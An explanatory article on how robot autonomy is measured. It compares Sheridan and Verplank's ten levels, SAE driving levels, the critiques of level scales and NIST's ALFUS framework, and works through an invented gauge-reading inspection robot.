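# Measuring robot autonomy: comparison with people and ties to an operator or commander

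## What robot autonomy means and what a measure of it must do

Robot autonomy is a robot's ability to pursue goals that people have given it, in a given setting, without outside help. A household vacuum cleaner that picks its own route across the carpet has some autonomy, and so does a drone that finishes a survey flight after losing its radio link. It is hard to say which of the two has more. Engineers need a measure of autonomy to tell whether a new design improves on the last one, commanders to know how much attention a robot will take from the people who run it, and regulators to decide when someone must be watching it. Researchers have proposed ranked lists, formulas and direct comparisons with human workers. Many also hold that a robot's autonomy can only be judged relative to someone, usually the person it works for.

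### The machine and the people around it

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that it has motors or other drives. The draft of the next edition keeps this wording. Under this definition, every robot has some degree of autonomy, but the definition gives no way to tell one degree from another. Other definitions are looser. Williams and Scharre collect several in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, one of which includes remote-controlled machines.

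Philosophers, by contrast, use "autonomy" to mean an individual's capacity for self-determination or self-governance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* article. Robots that are autonomous in the engineering sense do not choose their own ends. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) describes machine autonomy as functioning with little or no human intervention, "but for the purpose of doing some work for humans". In its example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, the autonomous part is deciding when and where to vacuum, which the owner would otherwise do.

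Automation means giving a machine all or part of a function that a person used to carry out. Many engineers reserve "autonomy" for machines that also respond to changes around them. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, illustrate the difference with a toaster. An ordinary toaster heats every kind of bread for the same time, even if the slice burns, whereas one that sensed how brown the bread was would count as autonomous. But under a British Ministry of Defence definition that Williams and Scharre reprint, the second toaster would still be only automated, because it follows fixed rules and anyone who knows them can predict the result. At least for simple machines, where to draw the line between automation and autonomy seems to be a matter of preference.

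The operator directs, supervises or helps the robot while it works. The commander sets the mission and its limits and answers for the result. In a small firm one person may do both jobs, but armed forces keep them apart. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to leave room for the judgement of "commanders and operators". The distinction matters most when communications fail. Visser's *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (2026) describes a delegated form of autonomy in which people leave decisions to a machine process that follows set directions and rules when it receives no input. Such a machine may work for hours without input from its operator while still bound by its commander's instructions.

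Most working robots fall under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors a machine that carries out the actions. Lackey, Barber and Martinez identify it by the form of the operator's commands, which are discrete instructions instead of continuous steering. The robot carries them out and reports back.

People often describe the operator's role in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, a person on the loop can watch and stop it, and a person out of the loop takes no part. *Principles into Practice* warns that a claim about human involvement may mislead unless it specifies which loop, since the term can cover anything from a strategic decision to a moment-to-moment adjustment. For example, an operator may be in the loop that decides where a walking robot goes but out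 of the loop that keeps it upright.

### An invented inspection robot

In an invented example, a robot must read 40 gauges in an industrial plant. It takes 60 minutes and reads 36 of them correctly (90 per cent). In that hour it calls its operator four times for 1.5 minutes each, taking six minutes of the operator's attention in total. A human inspector does the same round in 40 minutes and reads 38 correctly (95 per cent). The commander is the plant manager, who chose the gauges and the areas that the robot must keep out of. Scoring this robot by each of the proposed measures will show whether they agree in this case.

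Even the loop phrases describe this robot in more than one way, though its hardware and software stay the same. The operator is in the loop whenever the robot stops and waits for help. For the other 54 minutes, an operator who watches the camera feed with a hand near the stop button is on the loop, and one who has gone to lunch is out of it.

### Three senses of one word

In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Paul Scharre attributes much of the confusion to the use of "autonomy" for three different things. He had earlier led the working group that drafted the first version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, and he wrote for readers who wanted to know when "fully autonomous" military robots would arrive.

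Autonomy can refer to three things. The first is the person's command relationship to the machine, which phrases such as "human in the loop" describe. The second is the machine's complexity. People call a trip wire or an old mechanical thermostat "automatic", a rule-based system such as a programmable thermostat "automated", and a machine that learns or behaves in ways its designers could not predict from its code "autonomous". The boundaries between these categories are unclear, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs. The third is the function the machine has taken over. A self-driving car chooses its lane and speed, but a passenger chooses the destination, so the car is autonomous only for some functions.

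Scharre's test case is the mine and the toaster. Both work by a very simple mechanical switch, and in both, on his account, people are out of the loop once somebody has set the device going. A measure that looked only at the command relationship and the machine's complexity would give them the same score. Yet one browns bread and the other kills whoever steps on it. The difference lies wholly in the function, and anybody who folds the three senses into one number loses it. (A person standing in the kitchen can of course pop the toast early, which puts that person on the loop. This is a small objection, but it shows again that the command relationship depends on who happens to be present as well as on the device.)

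A weapon can also be autonomous in one sense, because it guides itself to a target, but not in another. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon classes some "fire and forget" homing munitions as only semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target. The classification does not depend on how sophisticated the guidance is.

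Research results are hard to interpret when different senses of autonomy are confused. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* cites one study that found people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases and another that found they trust it less. It suggests that both may be right, because the first appears to have measured autonomy by the level of human intervention and the second by the robot's cognitive capabilities. Averaging the two findings would give "no effect", which may be false for both kinds of autonomy.

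Scharre calls the three dimensions independent. This slightly overstates the case, since a mechanical timer could not read gauges under any form of supervision, but a robot's position on one dimension does not fix its position on the others, which is what matters for measurement. He concludes that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term and that one should ask which tasks a person does and which the machine does. In remarks to a United Nations meeting in April 2015, published by CNAS (2015), the think tank where he worked, he called the task "undoubtedly the most important" of the three dimensions. Andrew Williams, who edited a NATO volume with Scharre, would replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions", as he writes in his chapter of that volume.

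The advice is sound, but somebody still has to decide how to list the functions. Reading a gauge could count as one function or as five (driving to the gauge, finding it, focusing the camera, reading the needle and recording the figure). If the inspection robot does four of the five alone and needs help with the fifth, an assessor who counts one function would report that it lacks autonomy at reading gauges, while an assessor who counts five would report that it performs 80 per cent of the functions autonomously.

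If autonomy means pursuing given goals without outside help, it describes how a machine depends on its commander for a stated function, not how complex the machine is. A crude machine that never needs help with its one task is highly autonomous at that task, more so than a sophisticated machine that often needs help.

### Four demands on a measure

Four requirements for a measure of autonomy appear in different parts of the literature, where they serve different purposes. No founding paper seems to have combined them.

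A measure of robot autonomy should give the same result when different assessors examine the same robot on the same task. The inspection robot's four calls are easy to count only after someone has decided what counts as a call and whether to include a correction that the operator made without being asked.

It should also be implementable, meaning that somebody must be able to use it in design, testing or rules. These uses place different demands on a measure. Williams, in the same NATO volume, reports that a main reason for inventing levels of autonomy was to let defence leaders and designers check whether programmes had met their goals. He finds that simple lists of levels fit easily into policy and regulation but are too ambiguous for systems engineering. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that existing measures require information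 that assessors have only during design or testing, so a person who comes across an unfamiliar robot in operation cannot apply them. A visitor who met the inspection robot in a corridor, unlike the plant's engineers, could not look up what its software does.

The third demand is comparison with human performance, which requires a human baseline, the measured performance of stated people on the same task under stated conditions. Young (2007), in work at NASA on pilotless aircraft, compared an autonomous system's average mission success with that of a human operator controlling the same aircraft in the same simulated missions. The inspection example has such a baseline, but one inspector on one round is weak evidence about inspectors in general. A more serious problem is that accuracy and speed describe performance, and a robot can perform well without being autonomous. If the robot called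 its operator at every gauge and the operator read the dial through the camera, it might get all 40 right and beat the inspector.

Finally, anyone who reports a robot's autonomy should name the person it is autonomous from. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is relational, and separated autonomy from the environment from autonomy from other agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, defined the relation more exactly. An agent is autonomous from somebody or something for a particular goal and with respect to a particular resource that the goal requires; where it lacks that autonomy, it is dependent. A robot's autonomy therefore varies with the person or thing, goal and resource named. To read the gauges, the inspection robot depends on its operator for expert help four times an hour. It depends entirely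 on the plant manager for the choice of gauges. If a technician has to charge its battery, it also depends on the technician, which neither the number of calls nor the accuracy would show.

Some researchers do not accept the relational view. Goodrich and colleagues treat a robot's autonomy as a property of the machine, namely the set of algorithms that it can physically carry out. They also cite researchers who reject the social notion and define autonomy as an agent's use of its own capabilities to pursue its goals "without intervention by any other agent". But that definition still refers to other agents. A description of what a robot can do need not mention anyone else, and this may be enough for a designer. Showing that the robot works without help requires knowing whose help was available and what counted as help.

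### Ranks and quantities

Much of the dispute over particular measures is about the kind of number they produce. A rank gives only an order. "In", "on" and "out of the loop" form a rank. An article in Just Security notes that the machine has greater freedom of action at each step, but it is meaningless to ask whether the step from "in" to "on" is as large as the step from "on" to "out". The same is true of longer lists, including the ten-level ones that engineers have used for decades. Williams observes, in the volume by Williams and Scharre, that nobody can compare the gap between levels 1 and 2 with the gap between levels 7 and 8, and that level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3.

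This rules out some ordinary arithmetic, such as averaging. If two robots are ranked on a three-level scale for navigation and for reading gauges, robot A might get 1 and 3 while robot B gets 2 and 2. Both average 2, so they look equally autonomous. But the numbers only show order, so an assessor could label the top level 10 instead of 3. Robot A's average would then rise to 5.5 while robot B's stayed at 2, although neither robot had changed. Their averages were equal only because of how the levels were numbered.

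A true quantity has a unit, equal steps and, for the measures that matter here, a zero that means "none". Six minutes of an operator's attention is twice as much as three minutes, and the ratio is the same in seconds. One can add such figures, average them and compare them across robots that do the same job.

Some researchers want both kinds of number. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do chemistry, pairs each system's level with continuous measures, because systems at one level can differ a great deal in how far they depend on people. One of these measures is the mandatory human-intervention rate,

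$$R_{\rm H} = \frac{N_{\rm gate}}{N_{\rm decision}},$$

where $N_{\rm gate}$ is the number of points at which a person must step in and $N_{\rm decision}$ is the number of consequential decisions in the whole workflow. With 20 such decisions, a system that needs a person at one of them scores 0.05 and a system that needs a person at ten scores 0.5, even if both hold the same level. The rate shares a weakness with lists of functions, however. An assessor who splits the machine's share of the work into more and smaller "decisions" lowers the score without changing the machine.

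A measured quantity, such as minutes of help, is not itself an amount of autonomy. A robot that needs six minutes of help is not necessarily half as autonomous as one that needs three, because the second may have had an easier round. The measure from Goodrich and colleagues has a similar problem. It is a ratio that compares the ways a robot can succeed at its task with all the ways it can behave. A thermostat that only has to keep a room at or below a set temperature scores a perfect 1 if it has an adequate air conditioner and enough time. Goodrich and colleagues accept this result because the thermostat needs no human input, although it also cannot do much of interest.

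## Scales that rank who makes the decision

The most widely used ranking of autonomy came from research on underwater vehicles. In the 1970s, commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do their work alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied an intermediate option, underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controlled from a distance while a computer did some of the work. They distinguished ten ways the person and the computer could share a decision.

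### Ten levels for one decision

Their table ran to three pages, but most later writers use a one-column summary. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) compare the two in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The original had one column for what the person did and another for what the computer did, with arrows between them. The summary kept only the computer's column. The table below paraphrases the summary and adds back what the person does.

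| Level | What the computer does | What changes for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses one and acts on it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No longer has to search for options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Sees a shortlist, and may not know what is missing from it |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Judges one proposal, but can still choose something else |
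| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No longer carries out the action, but nothing happens without a yes |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time | Consents by staying silent |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Cannot prevent the action, but always hears of it |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never find out |
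| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Has no part |

The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and, at least for the action in question, out of the loop from level 7 up.

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 1 to level 5, the person hands over more of the work to the computer, starting with the search for options and ending with the action itself. At levels 5 and 6, the computer makes the same proposal and carries out the same action, but the default changes from not acting to acting, so if the operator has left the screen, the computer acts only at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and only the amount it tells the person changes.

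Sheridan and Verplank intended their levels for a single decision, such as whether to close a gripper now. The title of their table, which Johnson and colleagues quote, limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied the levels to whole vehicles and missions. Sheridan eventually remarked that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

### Rating four functions separately

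Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single score with a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each level ranges from fully manual to fully automatic. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information automatically and leaves the other two functions to whoever hears it. A garden sprinkler on a timer automates only those other two, so it waters the lawn even when it is raining.

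Designers can also use the model as a procedure. They propose a level of automation for each function, then ask how that level would affect the people involved, for instance whether they would be overloaded or lose track of what is going on. After that, they consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The effects on people come first because, as Parasuraman and colleagues argue, automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, someone who no longer steers has to supervise the steering.

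Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels suit some of these functions better than others. The level "acts unless vetoed" makes sense for choosing and carrying out an action but is an odd description of a camera collecting images. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses the scale for choosing and carrying out actions.

### Choosing a robot's level, and naming who takes over

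Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote a procedure for deciding how autonomous a robot should be. The designer first considers how much harm a failure at the task would do, who would answer for it and how complicated the surroundings are. The designer then decides which parts of the sensing, planning and acting the robot should do, and checks how much of that it can do. The answers lead to one of ten levels, from manual control to full autonomy. Finally, the designer considers how that level would affect the people around the robot, including whether they would accept the robot and know what it was doing. Goodrich and colleagues add that the approach requires a way for a person to influence the robot.

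In the inspection example, this procedure could give different levels for different gauges. Misreading the gauge on a rainwater tank would do little harm, so the robot could simply record the figure. Misreading the pressure gauge on a boiler could lead to an injury, so the plant manager might want a person to confirm that reading even if the robot reads both gauges equally well. The level therefore depends partly on the commander's decision about risk, which limits its use as a measurement of the robot.

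SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known scale outside robotics, which covers road vehicles. It has six levels and is more explicit than the older lists about failure. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when necessary without a prompt. At level 3 the system drives under stated conditions, and the person may stop watching but must take over when the system prompts them. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop on its own. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions.

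When a scale specifies who must take over, a passenger can tell whether it is safe to fall asleep, which would not be clear from "70 per cent autonomous". But the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on a test. A level 4 shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace ranks above a level 2 car that can handle most motorways.

The scale also counts a safe stop as success, even if the journey doesn't continue. Suppose the inspection robot stops safely whenever it gets stuck. By analogy, it would be at level 4 because nobody has to take over immediately, although it still needs its operator four times an hour to finish the round.

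### The inspection robot at two levels

Rating the robot on the ten levels requires assuming a few details about how it works. When it reads gauges, it operates at level 7, because it decides for itself where to place its camera, records the figure and sends the result to the operator's screen. When it cannot get a clear view, it is closest to level 3, because it stops, sends the operator three possible camera positions and waits for an answer.

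The fit is only approximate. At level 3 the person would normally carry out the chosen action, but here the robot drives to the chosen position itself, as it would at level 5. Rating the four functions separately removes the difficulty:

| Function | While reading a gauge | While asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Robot | Robot |
| Analysing it | Robot | Robot finds three views, operator compares them |
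| Choosing an action | Robot (level 7) | Operator, from a shortlist (level 3) |
| Carrying it out | Robot | Robot, once the operator has chosen |

An engineer can use this comparison to decide what to improve. The robot's wheels and camera work the same way in both columns, but it cannot judge a view, so spending money on better motors would not spare the operator any calls.

A manager who wants one figure for the whole round will be tempted to average. The robot spends 54 minutes at level 7 and six minutes at level 3, so the calculation is

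$$\frac{54 \times 7 + 6 \times 3}{60} = 6.6.$$

A robot that spends 54 minutes of an hour at level 7 and six minutes at level 3 has an average level of 6.6. That average falls between level 6, at which the operator has time to veto each action, and level 7, at which the operator has none. The operator is never given a veto period during the hour, so 6.6 describes an arrangement that never occurs. Minutes can be added but ranks can't, so a valid summary gives the time spent at each level, which also shows the shift between levels that the average hides.

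Even this summary depends on the assessor. If the operator is watching the camera feed with a hand near the stop button, two assessors using the same list might disagree. One might count the button as a veto and rate the robot at level 6, while the other might keep it at level 7 because the robot never pauses to allow a veto.

The level also doesn't show how good the robot is. If the plant disconnected the help function, the robot would have to guess at the four gauges it now asks about, and it would stay at level 7 throughout the round. If the operator's help accounts for four of its 36 correct readings and the guesses are all wrong, its score would drop to 32 out of 40. Its level would rise because it had become worse at knowing when to ask. According to Goodrich and colleagues, the scale permits this because Sheridan's levels presuppose the machine's capability and specify only who may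 start, stop or interrupt its behaviour.

### The case against levels

Some researchers think these faults cannot be fixed. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) list the belief that levels are useful as one of the myths and give seven objections to it, most of which appeared in the earlier article by Johnson and colleagues. A task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board had already told the department to stop debating definitions of levels.

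Bradshaw and colleagues' strongest argument against these scales is that autonomy has at least two dimensions, which a single list combines. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed. Because a failure would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

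Scales that rank who makes the decision mostly measure self-directedness. If the plant manager ordered that the operator approve every camera position, the inspection robot would fall from level 7 to level 5, even though its software and motors had not changed. That result makes sense for someone studying how the plant is run, but it is almost useless for someone comparing two robots to buy.

Johnson and colleagues describe a machine at level 6, with an added duty to report when asked, and show that the same description supports three different readings. The machine could count as semi-autonomous, since level 6 is about halfway up the list. It could count as fully autonomous, since it can do every part of the task itself. It could also count as having no autonomy, since it acts only at a person's request and under that person's direction.

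They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that filters the options for a person with no other source of information may settle the outcome before the person chooses, even though finding options seems a lesser job than choosing between them. If the inspection robot offers three camera positions and all of them miss the gauge, the operator can't see the gauge whichever one they choose. This objection goes further than the familiar complaint that the steps are unequal, because if it holds, the list can't be relied on even to rank the levels.

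A level of autonomy also means little without a specified task. Johnson and colleagues use the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government-funded competition for driverless cars, where some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. These cars were semi-autonomous on the course as a whole but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Almost any machine could be called fully autonomous if its task were defined narrowly enough. Other scales try to supply the missing context. ALFUS, a US framework for unmanned systems, also rates the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings, and Clough's scale for military drones uses a human pilot as its reference.

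A further objection is that the levels leave out optional help, such as a warning or word that the job is running late, which is much of what makes a teammate useful. Two inspection robots might both work at level 7, but only one might mention that a gauge's glass is getting dirty and will soon be unreadable, and the operator would much rather have that one. Johnson and colleagues propose that designers list what the person and the machine each need from the other at every stage, including optional help. For the robot's calls, the list would include why the robot rejected its first choice of view, which the operator needs to know to choose a better one.

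Two of the seven objections seem weaker. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that levels give designers too little guidance, and that the concept is not "human-centered" because designers must still be told separately to make machines usable and understandable. Both are true, but they show only that a list of ten arrangements is not a complete design method. Sheridan and Verplank offered the list to describe a designer's options, and it can be useful for that even if designers need other guidance to choose among them.

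### What designers still get from levels

Defenders of levels point to this more modest use. A robot's designer has to decide which jobs the person will do, and a short list of arrangements shows the options. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes two middle arrangements for a robot in someone's home. In one, the user must agree before the robot starts a suggested activity. In the other, the robot announces what it is doing and carries on unless the user objects. The first keeps the user in control but requires more conversation, while the second is less tiring but may make the user feel overruled. The two arrangements correspond to levels 5 and 6, and the designer of a care robot has to decide whether the robot needs the user's agreement before it acts.

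Levels can also be settings that a user changes. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a system in which people direct robots in a kitchen using eye movements and electrical signals measured from the scalp. At the lowest of its three levels, users steer the robot and command each action. At the middle level, they look at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest level, they choose only the food or drink they want. The difference between these levels matters in practice to a person who finds each command an effort, whether or not the levels are a good measure of autonomy.

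*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) provides experimental support for the idea that the division of work between person and computer matters. Thirty people carried out a simulated control task under various levels of automation, and the experimenters made the automation fail several times. Automation helped most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

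That last result shows that a designer who ignores how the work is divided may build something worse than either a manual or an automatic system. It also shows that performance need not rise or fall steadily along the scale, so nobody can predict the effect of a middle level from the levels next to it.

It is less certain how far such findings apply to real workplaces. Kaber himself later questioned the evidence. In a published reply, Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree. They want researchers to study the problems of real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial tasks, and they accept that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. So even people who have worked with levels for years do not consider them reliable for prediction.

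The two sides disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. The critics' best arguments are against assigning one level to a whole robot, and the defenders' best examples assign a level to one decision or one mode of use. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in medical care, similarly recommends reporting four things together: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. With all four reported, a hospital would have little need for an overall level.

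### A call for a military standard

Armed forces have a further reason to want common terms, since they buy machines from many companies and expect them to work together. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, November 2025) called for the Pentagon to set shared definitions of autonomy and a standard layer for "autonomy messaging and tasking", the exchange of information and orders between systems. Yamada is a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen and Schaefer at Shield AI, which sells autonomy software, and they acknowledge a commercial interest.

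They complain that vendors call anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent machine "autonomous", so buyers cannot tell what they are paying for. Each service also follows its own technical framework. They warn that aircraft, ships and ground systems might be unable to communicate in a crisis over Taiwan. They propose finding one layer on which everyone can agree and leaving companies free to compete above and below it, as happened with the internet's transport protocols and the USB plug.

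The comparison with USB supports the proposal for a common interface, but not the proposal for shared definitions. USB lets a computer exchange data with a printer or a camera without anyone agreeing on how clever either device is. Similarly, two drones could accept an order to search an area until a given time even if their makers disagreed completely about what autonomy means. Agreeing on definitions is a separate and probably harder task, since engineers have argued about them for decades.

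Yamada and Schaefer do not propose a numbered scale, and one of their examples suggests why one would be awkward. The US Army's Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance is a small flying munition that can loiter, follow a moving target with its own sensors and strike it. In most plans for its use, a person selects the target and confirms the attack. The decision to attack is therefore at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, while the tracking is at level 7 or higher. A buyer who asked only for "a level 7 munition" might get either a weapon that follows targets by itself or one that attacks them without approval.

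## Adding the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings

Counting only how often people step in ranks a robot that spends an hour alone in an empty room, achieving almost nothing, above a rescue robot that crosses a collapsed building and asks for help twice. For almost any purpose a buyer might have, that ranking is wrong. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) gives the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during its cycle, though engineers do not consider that enough to make it highly autonomous.

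The washing machine may still be highly autonomous at washing, but people who buy or regulate robots have to compare machines that do different jobs, so they need a way to record how hard each job is.

### The three axes of ALFUS

ALFUS began in July 2003, when NIST, the US standards institute, brought together people from more than 20 government organisations that built or used unmanned vehicles. The US Army wanted definitions it could write into the requirements for Future Combat Systems, then the Defense Department's largest planned family of robots. Huang, Messina and Albus report in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* that participants at the first workshop proposed several definitions of autonomy, including "having free will".

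The working group settled on a more modest definition. The glossary of NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system it communicates with. "Operator" here must also include the commander.

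The group first used "level of autonomy" for its whole scheme. It later limited that term to independence from people and renamed the scheme "contextual autonomous capability". The scheme has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Each axis has its own metrics.

The simplest metric of human independence is the share of the mission during which people intervene. For the inspection robot, this is six minutes in 60, or 10 per cent. A reference table in the framework puts 6 to 35 per cent in the band just below the top. Another metric is the share of the plan that people prepared in advance. A third ranks the kind of command the operator gives, from driving a single motor to assigning a whole mission. A fourth ranks how the robot communicates, from relying on people to decide what it should report to finding the right person and negotiating. Sheridan's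 levels could also be included.

The last metric, the operator's workload, has no agreed unit. Huang and colleagues wonder whether to measure it in screens, mouse clicks or the share of time the operator can look away.

Mission complexity depends on how many layers of smaller tasks a mission contains and how many decisions it requires. An army mission, for example, might be divided into tasks for a division, then for companies, single vehicles and finally one motor. Complexity also depends on how closely the robot must work with others, how much it must plan during the mission, and how well it must understand what is happening around it. Even a mission for one vehicle can be complex, for example if it involves identifying a person in a large city.

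For environmental complexity, the group proposed a ratio,

$$E = \frac{N_{\rm possible}}{N_{\rm correct}},$$

where $N_{\rm possible}$ is the number of choices open to the robot and $N_{\rm correct}$ is the number that serve the mission. In the middle of a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so $E = 1$. If no move is acceptable, $E$ is infinite. Suppose the inspection robot can put its camera in 12 places around a gauge. If three of them give a clear view, $E = 4$, and if a pipe blocks all but one, $E = 12$.

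The ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A robot on a bridge may have only one way to go, and that way is correct, so $E = 1$ however narrow the bridge is. The group therefore added a separate grading of difficulty, in which a bridge only 5 per cent wider than the vehicle would count as highly restrictive. It also listed weather, terrain, traffic, radio interference and the speed at which the surroundings change as sources of difficulty. It did not settle how to turn any of this into a score out of ten. Even soil type is hard to score, because a light vehicle may cross clay easily until heavy rain makes the same ground impassable.

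### Scoring the inspection robot

An ALFUS assessment has four steps. The assessor chooses and weights the metrics that apply, splits the mission into tasks until they are small enough to judge, scores the smallest tasks, and takes weighted averages of the scores until each axis has one figure for the whole mission.

Suppose that the inspection robot's hour consists of 25 minutes of driving between gauges, 20 minutes of getting a clear view and 15 minutes of reading and recording. All four calls to the operator come while it is trying to get a clear view. To keep the sums short, the assessor uses one metric per axis. The independence score is ten times the share of the task's time that passes without help, so getting a clear view scores

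$$10 \times \frac{20-6}{20} = 7.$$

The other scores are the assessor's own judgements out of ten.

| Task | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving between gauges | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting a clear view | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Reading and recording | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Average, equal weights | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Reporting the three scores separately, as 9 for independence, 4 for mission difficulty and 5 for the difficulty of the surroundings, shows that the robot needs little help with a fairly simple job in a moderately awkward place.

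Most of the working group wanted to stop at three numbers because they thought a single overall number would be too crude. But Huang, Messina and colleagues (2004), in *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, imagine an army general who may want only a value from 1 to 10, and test engineers who need to know what missions and surroundings a vehicle will face. At the first workshop, some participants objected to numbers altogether because numbered levels suggest equal steps, while others answered that soldiers find numbers easier to relate to.

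With equal weights, the general's number for the inspection robot is 6. Two other invented machines help show what a 6 means. The washing machine scores 10 for independence and 1 on each of the other axes. A bomb-disposal robot that a technician steers by remote control throughout scores 0 for independence and 9 on each of the other axes.

| Weights | Inspection robot (9, 4, 5) | Washing machine (10, 1, 1) | Bomb-disposal robot (0, 9, 9) |
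|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Independence counts three times | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Mission counts three times | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Surroundings count three times | 5.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The two added axes lower the washing machine's score, but they also raise the score of a machine that does nothing on its own to match or exceed the inspection robot's, depending on the weights. More extreme weights could put the inspection robot's score anywhere between 4 and 9, its lowest and highest axis scores, without any change to the robot.

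Averaging causes this fault because it lets a high score on one axis offset a zero on another. Huang and colleagues recognise a similar problem within the mission axis. A robot that perceives poorly cannot carry out complex behaviour however good its tactics are, so they suggest that the lower of the two scores should sometimes be used for both. Taking the lowest of the three axis scores would give the inspection robot 4, the washing machine 1 and the bomb-disposal robot 0. That order is much more sensible, although the result then reflects only each machine's lowest score.

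Changing the task weights has a less visible effect. If getting a clear view counts double because a missed gauge could be dangerous, the axis scores become 8.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The overall score rises only from 6.0 to 6.2, because the robot is rated less independent but its job is rated harder.

The framework's own worked example raises a further doubt. One subtask scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2, and the published calculation is

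$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8.$$

The published method divides by the number of metrics, while an ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, here 2.2, and gives 7.1. With the published method, two scores of 10 would produce 11, above the scale's maximum of 10. The group did not decide whether weights should add up to a fixed total. Until it had better guidance, it allowed only weights of 0 and 1 for metrics and axes. Even these weights can change a comparison. For example, leaving out the surroundings breaks the tie between the inspection robot and the bomb-disposal robot, 6.5 to 4.5.

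### Where assessors can part ways

*Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on autonomous systems from roboticlab.eu, lists the lack of a commonly agreed way to split up tasks as the first of ALFUS's drawbacks. If the plant has three floors and the assessor counts the driving on each as a separate task, the inspection robot's independence rises from 9 to 9.4, because four tasks now need no help and still only one does. Weighting each task by its minutes brings the figure back to 9 however finely the assessor divides the driving. This works because the minutes spent on the parts add up to the minutes spent on the whole, but mission complexity has no unit that adds up in this way.

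NIST recommended its own method of splitting tasks into subtasks. But Huang and colleagues accept that the same task may break down differently for machines with different abilities, so even if everyone used the same method, their lists of subtasks could differ.

The metrics also overlap. If a pipe hides a gauge, one assessor may call the surroundings complex, another may say the mission requires precise camera work, and a third may count the pipe under both. Because of this overlap, the working group discussed merging the two axes but decided to keep them separate.

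It also could not agree on whether a mission becomes less complex when a person helps. This matters for the inspection robot. The gauges it asked about were presumably the hardest to see, and the operator chose the view for each of them. Yet the robot's 6 and 7 for the difficulty of getting a clear view include those gauges, so it gets credit for obstacles that the operator overcame. It would be fairer to score the mission and surroundings only for the gauges that the robot handled alone, but that would require a record of each gauge, which the three separate averages do not provide.

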